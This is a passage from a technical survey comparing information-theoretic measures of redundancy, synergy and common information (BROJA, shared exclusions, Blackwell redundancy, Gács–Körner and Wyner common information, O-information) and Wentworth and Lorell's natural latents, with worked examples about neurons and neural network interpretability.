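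*Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) raises a different objection, that decision problems give a meaning to zero unique information but not to any particular positive amount. For example, the cautious neuron's 0.189 bits do not correspond to any particular gain in points. Bertschinger and colleagues had already conceded this. They defend the number indirectly, on the grounds that among measures that depend only on the pairs, theirs is the only one under which one can never prove from the pairs alone that synergy is present. This requirement is reasonable, since synergy should depend on how the sources combine, but it is further from the original idea of usefulness.

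BROJA is still used for language models. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) treats a reasoning step as one source and all the steps before it as the other, with the final answer as the target, so BROJA's two-source limit is not a problem. The method flags a step as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps is greater than both its unique and its synergistic information. On a dataset with labelled redundant steps, it was over 10 percentage points more accurate than baselines that used text similarity or information gain.

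### Shared exclusions

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, avoid decision theory and define redundancy through a logical statement. Suppose that X1 has the value x1 and X2 has the value x2. Someone who sees only X1 can confirm that "X1 is x1 or X2 is x2", and so can someone who sees only X2. Conversely, anything that follows from each reading separately also follows from this statement. Makkeh and colleagues therefore take the information in the statement as the shared information:

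i(y; x1, x2) = log₂ [p(y | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(y)]

The redundancy, I_sx, is the average of this quantity over all outcomes. For the two-bit copy, it equals the 0.415 bits of shared knowledge calculated earlier.

For XOR, it equals the −0.585 bits calculated earlier. When both inputs are 1, for example, the output is 0, and 00 is the only input pair that both observers can rule out. Ruling it out is correct but misleading, because it removes one of the two input pairs that give the true output and neither of those that give the false one, so the probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Since each input alone has no information about the output, its unique information must be +0.585 bits to cancel the negative redundancy. The synergy is then 0.415 bits instead of the expected 1 bit.

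For AND, the shared information is helpful when the inputs match and misleading when they differ. When the inputs are 00, both observers rule out 11, so the probability of an output of 0 rises from 3/4 to 1, which contributes 0.415 bits. When the inputs are 11, both rule out 00, so the probability of an output of 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which also contributes 0.415 bits. When the inputs differ, both rule out a pair whose output is 0, so the probability of the true output falls from 3/4 to 2/3, which contributes −0.170 bits. The average over the four cases is 0.123 bits.

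Makkeh and colleagues address complaints about negative values by splitting the measure into an informative part and a misinformative part. For XOR, these are 0.415 bits and 1 bit, and their difference is −0.585 bits. They prove that each part satisfies a version of Williams and Beer's axioms and has non-negative atoms. The split makes the negative values interpretable but doubles the number of quantities to report.

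A harder problem is that no observer in the original situation is in the position the measure describes. Someone who knew that both halves of the statement were true would know both inputs, and hence the output. To make sense of the average, Makkeh and colleagues have to imagine a messenger who sometimes sends statements with one false half, and then average only over the occasions when both halves were true.

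The measure can also make redundancy exceed the information in either source. For the two neurons that are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, it gives a redundancy of 0.588 bits, although each neuron carries only 0.531 bits of information. If one neuron is right and the other wrong, the shared statement leaves the odds of a dog unchanged, so the misleading evidence counts as unique to the neuron that is wrong. On average, each neuron's unique information is −0.057 bits. If the two neurons always made the same mistakes, the redundancy would be 0.531 bits. So unlike BROJA, shared exclusions responds to the dependence between the neurons, but here it assigns more redundancy when their errors are independent than when they are identical.

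The measure's advocates also find it practical because it has a value for every individual input, works for any number of sources, and changes smoothly with the probabilities, so a network can learn by following its gradient. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, chose it for that last reason. In their supervised networks, each neuron receives data through one set of connections and labels through another, and learns to output what the two have in common. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used it to treat every neuron in a layer as a separate source. They preferred it because it relies only on probability theory, but their method also works with other measures that handle many sources.

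### A variable that either source could supply

Another approach defines redundancy as the most information about Y in any variable Q that an observer could get from either source. The result depends on what it means to get Q from a source.

The strictest version, by Virgil Griffith and colleagues, requires Q to be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone. It extends the Gács–Körner common information, which measures what two variables share without a target. For AND the redundancy is 0, because independent inputs have no function in common except a constant. It is also 0 for the cautious and eager neurons. Any Q determined by each neuron alone would have to stay the same when only the eager neuron fell silent, and also when only the cautious one did, so Q would be constant.

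A looser version, also by Griffith and a colleague, requires only that Q add no information about Y once X1 is known, and none once X2 is known. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) shows that the best Q for AND is the OR of the two inputs. If X1 is 0, the output must be 0, and if X1 is 1, Q is always 1, so Q adds nothing in either case. The same holds for X2. Q has 0.123 bits of information about the output, which happens to equal the value from shared exclusions.

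Kolchinsky's own version uses Blackwell's ordering. Q may be any variable that someone could imitate from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone, by adding a random step:

R = max I(Q;Y), where both X1 and X2 are at least as informative as Q in Blackwell's ordering

*Partial information decomposition* (2024) describes this as the most information anyone can have about Y without outperforming any source in any decision.

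For example, with the cautious neuron, we report "dog" whenever it fires, and also one time in three when it doesn't. With the eager neuron, we report "no dog" whenever it is silent, and also one time in three when it fires. Either way, the report is right two-thirds of the time, both for dogs and for other pictures. No report that can be produced from each neuron alone is more informative, so the redundancy is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits.

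For AND, Kolchinsky's redundancy is the full 0.311 bits that each input carries about the output, because both inputs relate to the output in the same way. This definition requires only that Q can be produced from each input separately. Griffith's versions give less because they require Q to have a joint distribution with the actual inputs. A Q with 0.311 bits would then have to equal both X1 and X2, which is impossible because they sometimes differ.

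The most serious objection is that the parts no longer add up to the total. One example is a two-bit copy whose bits are fair but agree 90% of the time. Kolchinsky proves that the redundancy for a copied target equals the Gács–Körner common information, which is 0 here. Each source then has 1 bit of unique information, although the target contains only 1.469 bits. The standard equations would give a synergy of −0.531 bits.

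Kolchinsky avoids this by measuring synergy separately. Union information is the least information a variable can carry while being at least as good as every source in every decision, and synergy is whatever the sources jointly provide beyond it. The union information here is the full 1.469 bits, so the synergy is 0. Kolchinsky also proves that this synergy always equals BROJA's. He responds to the mismatch with the total by arguing that we shouldn't expect information to obey the rule that relates the sizes of overlapping sets. The earlier example of two bits and their XOR supports this by showing that the rule conflicts with independent identity once there are three sources.

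This reply deals with the arithmetic, but not with the example's sensitivity to noise. Blackwell redundancy falls from 1 bit when the two bits always agree to 0 when they agree 99% of the time, while BROJA still gives 0.919 bits in the second case. If the target is the joint activity of two neurons, a little noise could therefore reduce the measured redundancy to 0. The problem is much less severe when the target is a label. For example, two neurons that each identify dogs correctly 90% of the time have 0.531 bits of Blackwell redundancy, even if their mistakes are independent.

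There may also be no single best answer to what the shared information is. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that two sources need not have a greatest lower bound in Blackwell's ordering, in which case several candidates for Q may be incomparable. Choosing the one with the most mutual information determines the amount of redundancy, but two equally informative candidates could still contain different information.

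### The measures side by side

The table gives the redundancy in bits. "Common function" is Griffith's strict version, and "Blackwell" is Kolchinsky's.

| Example | Minimum mutual information | BROJA | Shared exclusions | Common function | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −0.585 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0 |
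| Two-bit copy, bits agree 90% of the time | 1 | 0.531 | 0.784 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate and XOR combined | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious and eager neurons | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Two neurons, each right 90% of the time, independent mistakes | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0 | 0.531 |

The duplicate is the only example on which all the measures agree. Minimum mutual information, BROJA and Blackwell redundancy also agree whenever the two sources have the same statistical relation to the target, as they do in AND and in the last row. Unlike minimum mutual information, BROJA and Blackwell redundancy show whether either neuron could replace the other as a detector. None of the three shows whether the two neurons tend to fail on the same pictures, because all three depend only on how each neuron relates to the target. Judging whether a network would benefit from combining the two neurons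 also requires looking at the synergy.

The row for the combined system shows shared exclusions mixing effects that the other measures separate. The two sources hold an identical bit, which should give 1 bit of redundancy, but the XOR part subtracts 0.585, leaving 0.415. An experimenter who found 0.415 bits in a real network could not tell from that number alone whether it came from this system or from the two-bit copy.

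### Many neurons and continuous activations

Minimum mutual information extends to any number of sources and to continuous values, since it needs only the mutual information of each source with the target. BROJA's redundancy is limited to two sources. Its synergy extends to more, and so does its unique information in one useful case, where we measure the information about the target that one neuron carries and all the others together do not. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this amount cannot increase when we add another neuron to the comparison group.

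Shared exclusions works for any number of sources and has a continuous version. The common-function measure also works for many sources but isn't very useful for continuous data. It is 0 for any Gaussian sources whose joint distribution is non-degenerate, because even slight independent noise prevents two observers from computing exactly the same value.

Blackwell redundancy is difficult to compute for discrete variables because the number of candidate solutions can grow exponentially. Kolchinsky (2026) shows that it is much easier to compute for Gaussian variables. If the target has two dimensions, we can draw each source as an ellipse that extends further in the directions the source is more informative about. A source with no information is a circle. The redundancy corresponds to the largest ellipse that contains this circle and fits inside every source's ellipse. The union information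 corresponds to the smallest ellipse that encloses all the sources' ellipses. The method handled systems with up to a thousand dimensions or sources.

Kolchinsky tested the method on a simulated controller that keeps a drifting particle in place, using a noisy sensor and a memory of earlier readings. The sources were the sensor and the memory, and the target was the force the controller applied. When the sensor was accurate, all of the memory's information about the force was redundant. As the sensor became noisier, redundancy fell and synergy rose to 39% of the total information. At very high noise, the sensor's information became the redundant part. These results match what an engineer would expect, but the system is Gaussian by design. Real activations often aren't Gaussian, in which case the method gives only bounds or approximations unless the data meet special conditions.

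### Which measure to use

The same paper compares the measures that work for Gaussian variables and any number of sources. In one test, the target consists of two independent numbers, and each of the two sources is a noisy reading of a different number. Kolchinsky expects no redundancy, because the sources concern unrelated features. Minimum mutual information gives half a bit, and I_min, shared exclusions and another measure based on individual outcomes also give positive values. A measure by Robin Ince, which compares changes in surprise, gives the expected 0. Kolchinsky then adds a third source that reads a mixture of the two numbers. Adding a source should never increase what all the sources share, but Ince's measure becomes positive, which leaves Blackwell redundancy as the only measure that gives 0 in both tests.

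Kolchinsky concludes that Blackwell redundancy is the only existing measure of this kind that meets both conditions. But the comparison doesn't show which conditions matter. Advocates of shared exclusions knowingly reject both and would expect their measure to fail. The tests are a bigger problem for minimum mutual information, which lacks a comparable justification for counting two unrelated readings as the same.

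Riedl and Rosas recommend checking whether a result also holds under a different measure. This check is informative only if the measures differ in the relevant way. A finding that holds under minimum mutual information and BROJA is more convincing than one that holds under minimum mutual information and I_min, because BROJA distinguishes the dog neuron from the indoor neuron, while minimum mutual information and I_min do not.

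For two neurons and a known label, BROJA and Blackwell redundancy are the best choices, because both have a clear meaning when one neuron can replace the other. With more than two neurons, only Blackwell redundancy keeps that meaning. It is also more useful for finding shared concepts. BROJA and minimum mutual information only give an amount, but calculating Blackwell redundancy also produces Q, a description of what the neurons share about the target, which the researcher must still specify first. In the dog example, Q is a report that is right two-thirds of the time, and the calculation shows how to obtain it from each neuron.

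## Shared information without a target

Someone who doesn't yet know which concepts two networks share can't name a target and has only the two representations, X1 and X2. In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two ways to measure what such a pair has in common. Both use a latent, a variable that we don't observe directly but define by its probabilistic relation to the variables we do observe. The first measure requires that the latent can be computed exactly from either representation alone, and the second requires that the latent account for all the dependence between the two. The measures can give very different values, even for a pair of coin flips.

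### What both sides can compute

Péter Gács and János Körner published their definition in 1973. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy of any variable that someone could compute exactly from X1 alone and also from X2 alone:

K(X1;X2) = max H(W), where W = f(X1) = g(X2)

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates K with two camera systems that label traffic at the same junction. Whenever one system labels a vehicle "car", the other labels it either "sedan" or "SUV". Each label shows that the object is a light vehicle, but only the second system distinguishes sedans from SUVs. K is the entropy of the finest set of categories on which the two systems always agree.

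*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes a simple way to find these categories using a graph. The possible values of X1 go in one column and those of X2 in another, with a line between any two values that can occur together. Since f and g must agree on every pair that can occur, values joined by a line must get the same category. The finest categories are therefore the connected pieces of the graph. For example, let A, B and C be independent fair bits, with X1 = (A,B) and X2 = (A,C). The graph has one piece for A = 0 and another for A = 1, so K is 1 bit.

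### What explains the dependence

Aaron Wyner proposed the other definition in 1975. The Wyner common information is the least information that a latent W must carry about the pair in order to make the two sides independent:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), where X1 and X2 are independent given W

Karakasis and Saad give the example of two microphones recording the same speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but once the voice is known, one recording provides no further information about the other. Taking the minimum matters because a latent that contained both recordings in full would also leave no dependence between them. When X1 = (A,B) and X2 = (A,C), the best latent is A, and the measure C is 1 bit, the same as K.

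Mutual information always lies between the two:

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2)

Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality. If W is a function of X1, then X1 has at least as much information about X2 as W does. If W is also a function of X2, the information W has about X2 is H(W), so H(W) cannot exceed I(X1;X2). For Wyner's latent, X1 depends on X2 only through W, so W must have at least as much information about X1 as X2 does. All three quantities are equal only when the part that can be computed from either variable alone also explains all the dependence between them, as A does in the example.

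### The noisy copy

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is flipped 10% of the time.

| X1 | X2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of an event with a 10% chance, or 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The Gács–Körner common information is 0. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can all occur, so f(0) must equal both g(0) and g(1), and f(1) must equal g(1). Every value therefore gets the same category, so the category has no entropy.

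Wyner's version uses a hidden fair bit W, with X1 and X2 as separate noisy copies of it, each flipped with probability a. The copies differ when exactly one is flipped, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a = 0.053. Each copy then has 0.298 bits of entropy given W, and the pair has 1.469 bits in total, so W provides 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits of information about the pair. Wyner proved that this is the minimum for any latent that makes X1 and X2 conditionally independent. Using X1 as the latent also meets this condition, but it provides 1 bit of information about the pair.

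X1 and X2 together do not determine the best latent, W. When they disagree, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So the noisy copy has a latent that explains the dependence, but no non-trivial latent that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions, at least approximately.

The two numbers are also data rates on the common link in a network that Robert Gray and Wyner studied. A sender describes a long run of such pairs to two receivers, one of which must recover X1 and the other X2, over a common link to both and a private link to each. To keep the total at its minimum of 1.469 bits per pair, the sender must put at least 0.873 bits on the common link. Each receiver then gets 1.171 bits, more than the 1 bit it needs. If no receiver may get more than it needs, nothing can go on the common link, and the total rises to 2 bits.

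### Why noise removes the Gács–Körner part

The argument for the noisy copy doesn't depend on the 10%. If every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, however rarely, the drawing has only one piece and K is 0.

| Chance of a flip | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.189 | 0.610 |
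| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that K is discontinuous in the probabilities, whereas C is uniformly continuous. Blackwell redundancy equals K when the target is a copy of the sources, so this discontinuity explains why it is so sensitive to noise in that case.

Gaussian variables have the same problem. If two of them have a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information is 1.2 bits and their Wyner common information is 2.1 bits, but K is 0. More data doesn't help, even if two observers each see a long run of noisy copies and accept a small risk of disagreement. Gács and Körner proved in "Common information is far less than mutual information" that as this risk goes to zero, the entropy per copy that the observers can agree on also goes to zero.

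When two networks are deterministic and each gives different pictures different activations, K equals the picture's entire entropy, as mutual information does. If a little added noise makes every pair of activations possible, K falls to 0, and neither value helps identify the concepts the networks share.

### Relaxed versions

One remedy is to allow some uncertainty about W. Karakasis and Saad describe a version by Salamatian and colleagues in which W must be a function of X1, but knowing X2 may leave up to δ bits of uncertainty about W. For a single noisy copy, the only non-trivial choice is W = X1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The result therefore depends on the researcher's choice of δ, and is 0 bits for any δ below 0.469 and 1 bit for any δ above it.

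We can also relax Wyner's definition by allowing up to γ bits of mutual information to remain between X1 and X2 once W is known. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) states that the relaxed common information changes continuously with γ, is never less than I(X1;X2) − γ, and reaches 0 once γ is as large as the mutual information. With γ = 0.1, the relaxed common information of the noisy copy is still at least 0.431 bits.

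Yu and Tan describe a family of measures that connects the two definitions. It uses the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. This is 0.8 for the noisy copy. K is positive only when the maximal correlation is 1, so it is 0 even at 0.99. Each measure in the family is the least information a latent can carry if conditioning on it reduces the maximal correlation to at most β. At β = 0 this is Wyner's common information, and it approaches K as β approaches 1.

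*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version that a neural network can learn from images. It allows W to be random, but requires its distribution given X1 to match its distribution given X2 for every pair that can occur. When the variables are discrete, this condition is no weaker than the original, because an argument in Yu and Tan shows that the distribution of W cannot change within a connected piece. In the noisy copy, for example, W must have the same distribution whatever the values of X1 and X2, so it carries no information about them. Training does relax the definition, because it penalises differences between the two distributions instead of forbidding them.

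The method did work on artificial images. Kleinman and colleagues made pairs of pictures of simple 3D scenes that differed in floor, wall and object colour but shared their other features. The network put the three colours in the latents private to each picture and the other features in the shared latents. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network will separate the shared features from the private ones, but may not separate the shared features from each other. They also note that the amount of information in the learned latent is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information.

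### More than two variables

Adding a variable can lower K but never raise it, because one more observer has to be able to compute W. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) shows that C can only rise or stay the same, because W has to explain more dependence. Suppose that three neurons each hold a different two of three independent fair bits, so that every pair of neurons has a different bit in common. C is 1 bit for each pair but 3 bits for all three neurons, although no bit is common to all three. For large groups, C therefore measures how much information W needs to explain all the overlaps, and a high value doesn't mean that the whole group shares anything.

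A cheaper option is to summarise the group with a few entropies. The total correlation is the difference between the entropies of the separate variables and the entropy of the whole:

TC = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1,…,Xn)

The dual total correlation is the part of the whole's entropy that is not private to any single variable:

DTC = H(X1,…,Xn) − Σ H(Xi | all the others)

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, interpret TC as the strength of the constraints that tie the variables together and DTC as the amount of randomness they share. They named the difference the O-information:

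Ω = TC − DTC

Three copies of a fair bit have one bit of shared randomness and two constraints, since the second and third copies must both match the first. TC is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 and DTC is 1, so Ω is +1. An XOR triple, where the third bit is the XOR of two independent fair bits, has two bits of randomness and one constraint. TC is 3 − 2 = 1 and DTC is 2, so Ω is −1. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

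| System | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of a bit | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR triple | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies and a separate XOR triple | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three separate pairs of duplicates | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With three variables, Ω equals interaction information, but with four it distinguishes copies from XOR, which interaction information does not. Ω is +2 for four copies of a bit and −2 for four bits where the last is the XOR of the other three. Rosas and colleagues prove that for n binary variables, only copies reach the maximum of n − 2 and only the XOR reaches the minimum of 2 − n.

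Between these extremes, the O-information is much harder to interpret. It is additive over independent subsystems, so the copies and the XOR triple cancel when combined in one system. TC and DTC separately show that the six bits are not independent, but three pairs of duplicates, which contain no XOR, have the same values. Ω is always 0 for two variables, so it also does not detect a pair of identical neurons that are independent of the rest of the network.

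Rosas and colleagues suggest also examining parts of the system. In the six-bit system, the two triples give +1 and −1. But 100 neurons contain 161,700 triples, and the cancellation can also happen inside one triple. If we pair each copy with one of the XOR bits, we get three two-bit variables whose O-information is 0, and any two of them also give 0. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) writes the value for a triple as the difference between the average mutual information between two of the variables and the same average once the third is known. Both averages are 1 bit for the paired bits and 0 for independent variables, so reporting them at least shows that something has cancelled.

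Even a clearly positive O-information doesn't show where the redundancy is. By Rosas and colleagues' bounds, the O-information of ten binary neurons has to exceed 7, out of a maximum of 8, to guarantee that every pair of neurons is dependent. The measure's main advantage is that it needs only 2n + 1 entropies for n neurons, or 201 for 100 neurons. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as giving up the fine structure of PID for scalability.

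### Shannon invariants

A similar shortcut works when there is a target but too many sources for the full lattice. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shannon invariants* that some averages over the atoms depend only on entropies, so they are the same under every redundancy measure that obeys the PID equations. They propose two such averages. One is of each atom's degree of redundancy, which is the number of single sources that supply its information on their own. The other is of its degree of vulnerability, which is the number of sources whose loss would make that information unavailable.

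| Atom | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 3 | 0 |
| {3}{12} | 1 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 0 | 0 |
| {12}{13} | 0 | 1 |
| {123} | 0 | 3 |

Each average weights the atoms by their share of the total information about the target:

average redundancy = Σ I(Xi;Y) / I(X1,…,Xn;Y)

average vulnerability = Σ I(Xi;Y | all other sources) / I(X1,…,Xn;Y)

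The first formula works because I(Xi;Y) contains exactly those atoms that source i can supply on its own. If three sources can each supply an atom on their own, it appears three times in the sum, so its count equals its degree of redundancy. Similarly, the conditional terms in the second formula count an atom once for every source required to obtain it.

For a duplicate, the average redundancy is 2 and the average vulnerability is 0, and for XOR the values are reversed. With two sources, the averages always add up to 2, so they provide no more information than interaction information does. Both are 1 for the two-bit copy and also for the duplicate and XOR combined. They are separate measurements only with three or more sources.

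Gutknecht and colleagues interpret an average redundancy above 1 as proof that more than one source supplies some of the information, provided that no atom is negative. This condition can fail, as it does for two independent fair bits and their XOR, with all three bits as the target. Under the independent identity axiom, no two of these sources share any information, and the average redundancy is above 1, at 1.5, only because the axiom makes one atom negative. The guarantee is also weak in large layers. With five neurons, an average redundancy of 2 implies that at least a quarter of the information is redundant, but with 128 neurons the guaranteed minimum is less than 1%.

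Gutknecht and colleagues computed both averages for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with the correct digit as the target. They rounded every activation to one of eight levels and treated the training images as the whole population so that they could calculate the probabilities exactly. In three successive layers of five neurons each, average redundancy rose sharply during the first pass through the data and was higher in later layers. Average vulnerability fell during training and was lower in later layers. They suggest that later layers hold less information about the picture, which leaves more room to repeat information relevant to the label. They also suggest, but didn't test, that this repetition may make the network more robust to small changes in the input.

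They also studied a network that compresses and then reconstructs pictures of faces, this time with the input picture as the target. The layers that reconstruct the picture were more redundant than layers of the same size that compress it. When the narrowest layer had 128 neurons, average vulnerability was 0 in every layer, to within numerical error. With only 12 to 20 neurons, that layer was less redundant, and its redundancy fell as its size decreased.

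These results may reflect the neurons' capacity more than what they represent. Identifying one of 100,000 pictures takes at most 16.6 bits, and a neuron with eight levels can carry up to 3 bits, so as few as six neurons could be enough. In a layer of 128 neurons, removing any one would then lose no information, and average redundancy could be as high as 23, even if every neuron responded to a different feature of the face.

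## Natural latents: concepts defined by redundancy

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to explain concepts using ideas closely related to those of Gács, Körner and Wyner. His work starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the *Natural Abstraction* page on the online forum LessWrong divides into two claims. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary far simpler than the system itself. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. For instance, someone across the room from a spinning gear can ignore the motion of its atoms and keep track of how fast it turns. Wentworth proposes finding such summaries by looking for redundant information.

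### What survives resampling

Any small patch of the gear reveals its speed, as Wentworth points out in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). If we lost our data on one patch, we could still get the speed from the others. He turns this observation into a procedure:

1. Start with a value for every variable in the system.
2. Discard the value of one variable, and draw a new value from its distribution given all the others.
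3. Repeat with randomly chosen variables for a long time.

The redundant information is the mutual information between the starting values and the final ones. Statisticians use the same procedure, Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the final values to be independent of the starting ones, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting values that persists however long the procedure runs.

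In his simplest example, X1 is a coin flip and X2 is a written record of it. If the record is always right, we can discard the coin's value and restore it from the record, then discard the record and restore it from the coin, and repeat this forever without losing the bit. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error. After ten steps, only about 0.01 bits of information about the original flip remain, and the amount approaches zero as the steps continue. With two variables, the information that survives is exactly what we can compute from either variable alone, so the resampling definition gives the Gács–Körner common information.

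Larger systems can preserve information for a long time, but not forever. Suppose that 10,000 people independently measure the same stick, and we alternately resample its length given the measurements and the measurements given its length. Each round shifts the average by roughly 1% of one person's typical error. The shifts partly cancel, so after 100 rounds the average has moved by only about a tenth of that error. The length is therefore redundant for practical purposes, but it would be preserved through unlimited rounds only if there were unlimited measurements.

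Wentworth's main theorem about resampling relies on such a limit. It concerns systems in which each part interacts directly only with its neighbours. Once we know everything that survives resampling, parts that are far enough apart are independent. If only the gear's rotation survives, then once we know the rotation, the rattling of atoms on one side gives no information about the rattling on the other.

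Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review*, objected that such results apply only to infinite systems and aren't the limit of any sensible result about finite ones. The world contains only finitely many windows, so the theorem can't explain the concept of a window. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the same research in 2023, added that useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

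### Two conditions on a latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace resampling with two conditions that apply to as few as two variables and come with explicit error terms. The first condition is that the latent Λ explains the dependence between the observed variables. Such a latent is a mediator, and its error is the dependence that remains:

mediation error = I(X1;X2|Λ)

The second condition is that each observed variable determines the latent on its own. Such a latent is a redund, and its error is the uncertainty that remains after reading one variable:

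redundancy error = H(Λ|X1) or H(Λ|X2), whichever is larger

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. It is exact if both errors are zero and approximate if they are small.

Suppose that X1 and X2 are two photographs of the same dog. Each shows whether the dog is a poodle or a beagle, and whether the photographer was indoors. The breed and the two settings are independent fair bits. We can then compare several candidate latents:

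| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | Redund only |
| Breed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Natural latent |
| Everything in the first photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 | Mediator only |
| Breed and both settings | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mediator only |

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and an observer can estimate it precisely from either region. The detailed motions of the molecules in the two regions are approximately independent given that temperature.

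### Why a mediator determines every redund

The theory rests on one theorem. If M is any mediator and R is any redund over the same observed variables, then M determines R. For two variables and no errors, the proof takes four steps:

1. Since R is a redund, we can compute it from either variable, so R = f(X1) = g(X2).
2. Fix a value of M. X1 and X2 are then independent, and therefore f(X1) and g(X2) are independent as well.
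3. But f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal. If they could still take more than one value, learning the first would tell us the second, and they would not be independent.
4. So R has only one possible value for each value of M.

In the photographs, the breed appears on both sides. Any latent that explains all the dependence between them must therefore include the breed.

The version with errors is easiest to prove with mutual information, the language into which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates the theorem. We start by splitting our uncertainty about R, given M, into a part that X2 removes and a part that it doesn't:

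H(R|M) = I(R;X2|M) + H(R|X2,M)

The last term is at most H(R|X2), the redundancy error for X2. To bound the other term, note that X1 nearly determines R. Whatever R reveals about X2 is therefore at most what X1 reveals about X2, plus the H(R|X1) bits of R that X1 leaves open. This gives

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

So the uncertainty about the redund is at most one mediation error plus two redundancy errors. Unlike the resampling theorem, this result applies directly to finite systems.

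A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, which has three consequences. Because it is a redund, it is a function of every mediator, so it is the smallest latent that explains the dependence between the variables. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redund, so it is the largest latent that each variable determines on its own. Any two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other, so they hold the same information even if they label it differently. When the conditions hold only approximately, each leaves a little uncertainty about the other.

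### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observed variables but use different latents to explain them. Philosophers have long worried that two theories can agree on every prediction and still describe the world in unrelated terms. Both agents' latents are mediators, and Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses.

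She has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, the guarantee holds because a natural latent is a function of every mediator. For the converse, suppose Bob uses the first photograph, X1, as his latent. This is a mediator, because someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about it from the second photograph, X2. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2 as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 as well. Her latent is then both a redund and a mediator, and therefore natural.

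A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that the converse depends on covering every possible Bob. The necessity claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because some of these Bobs, such as one who memorises whole photographs and forms no other concepts, are not very plausible minds. If we knew Bob had limited memory, for example, Alice might be able to translate latents that aren't natural.

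The guarantee also applies in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain the breed and both settings, and then Alice can't reconstruct it from the breed alone. If both agents use natural latents, translation works both ways. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that language may rely on this. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. They must therefore already have a short list of candidates. Natural latents would be good candidates because other speakers would have them too.

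### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the size of the errors with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. Carol flips the coin 2,000 times. X1 is the first 1,000 flips and X2 is the second 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator because X1 and X2 are independent once we know the bias.

The median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, is an approximate redund. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch usually has the same median, though the two can differ if the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits of remaining uncertainty.

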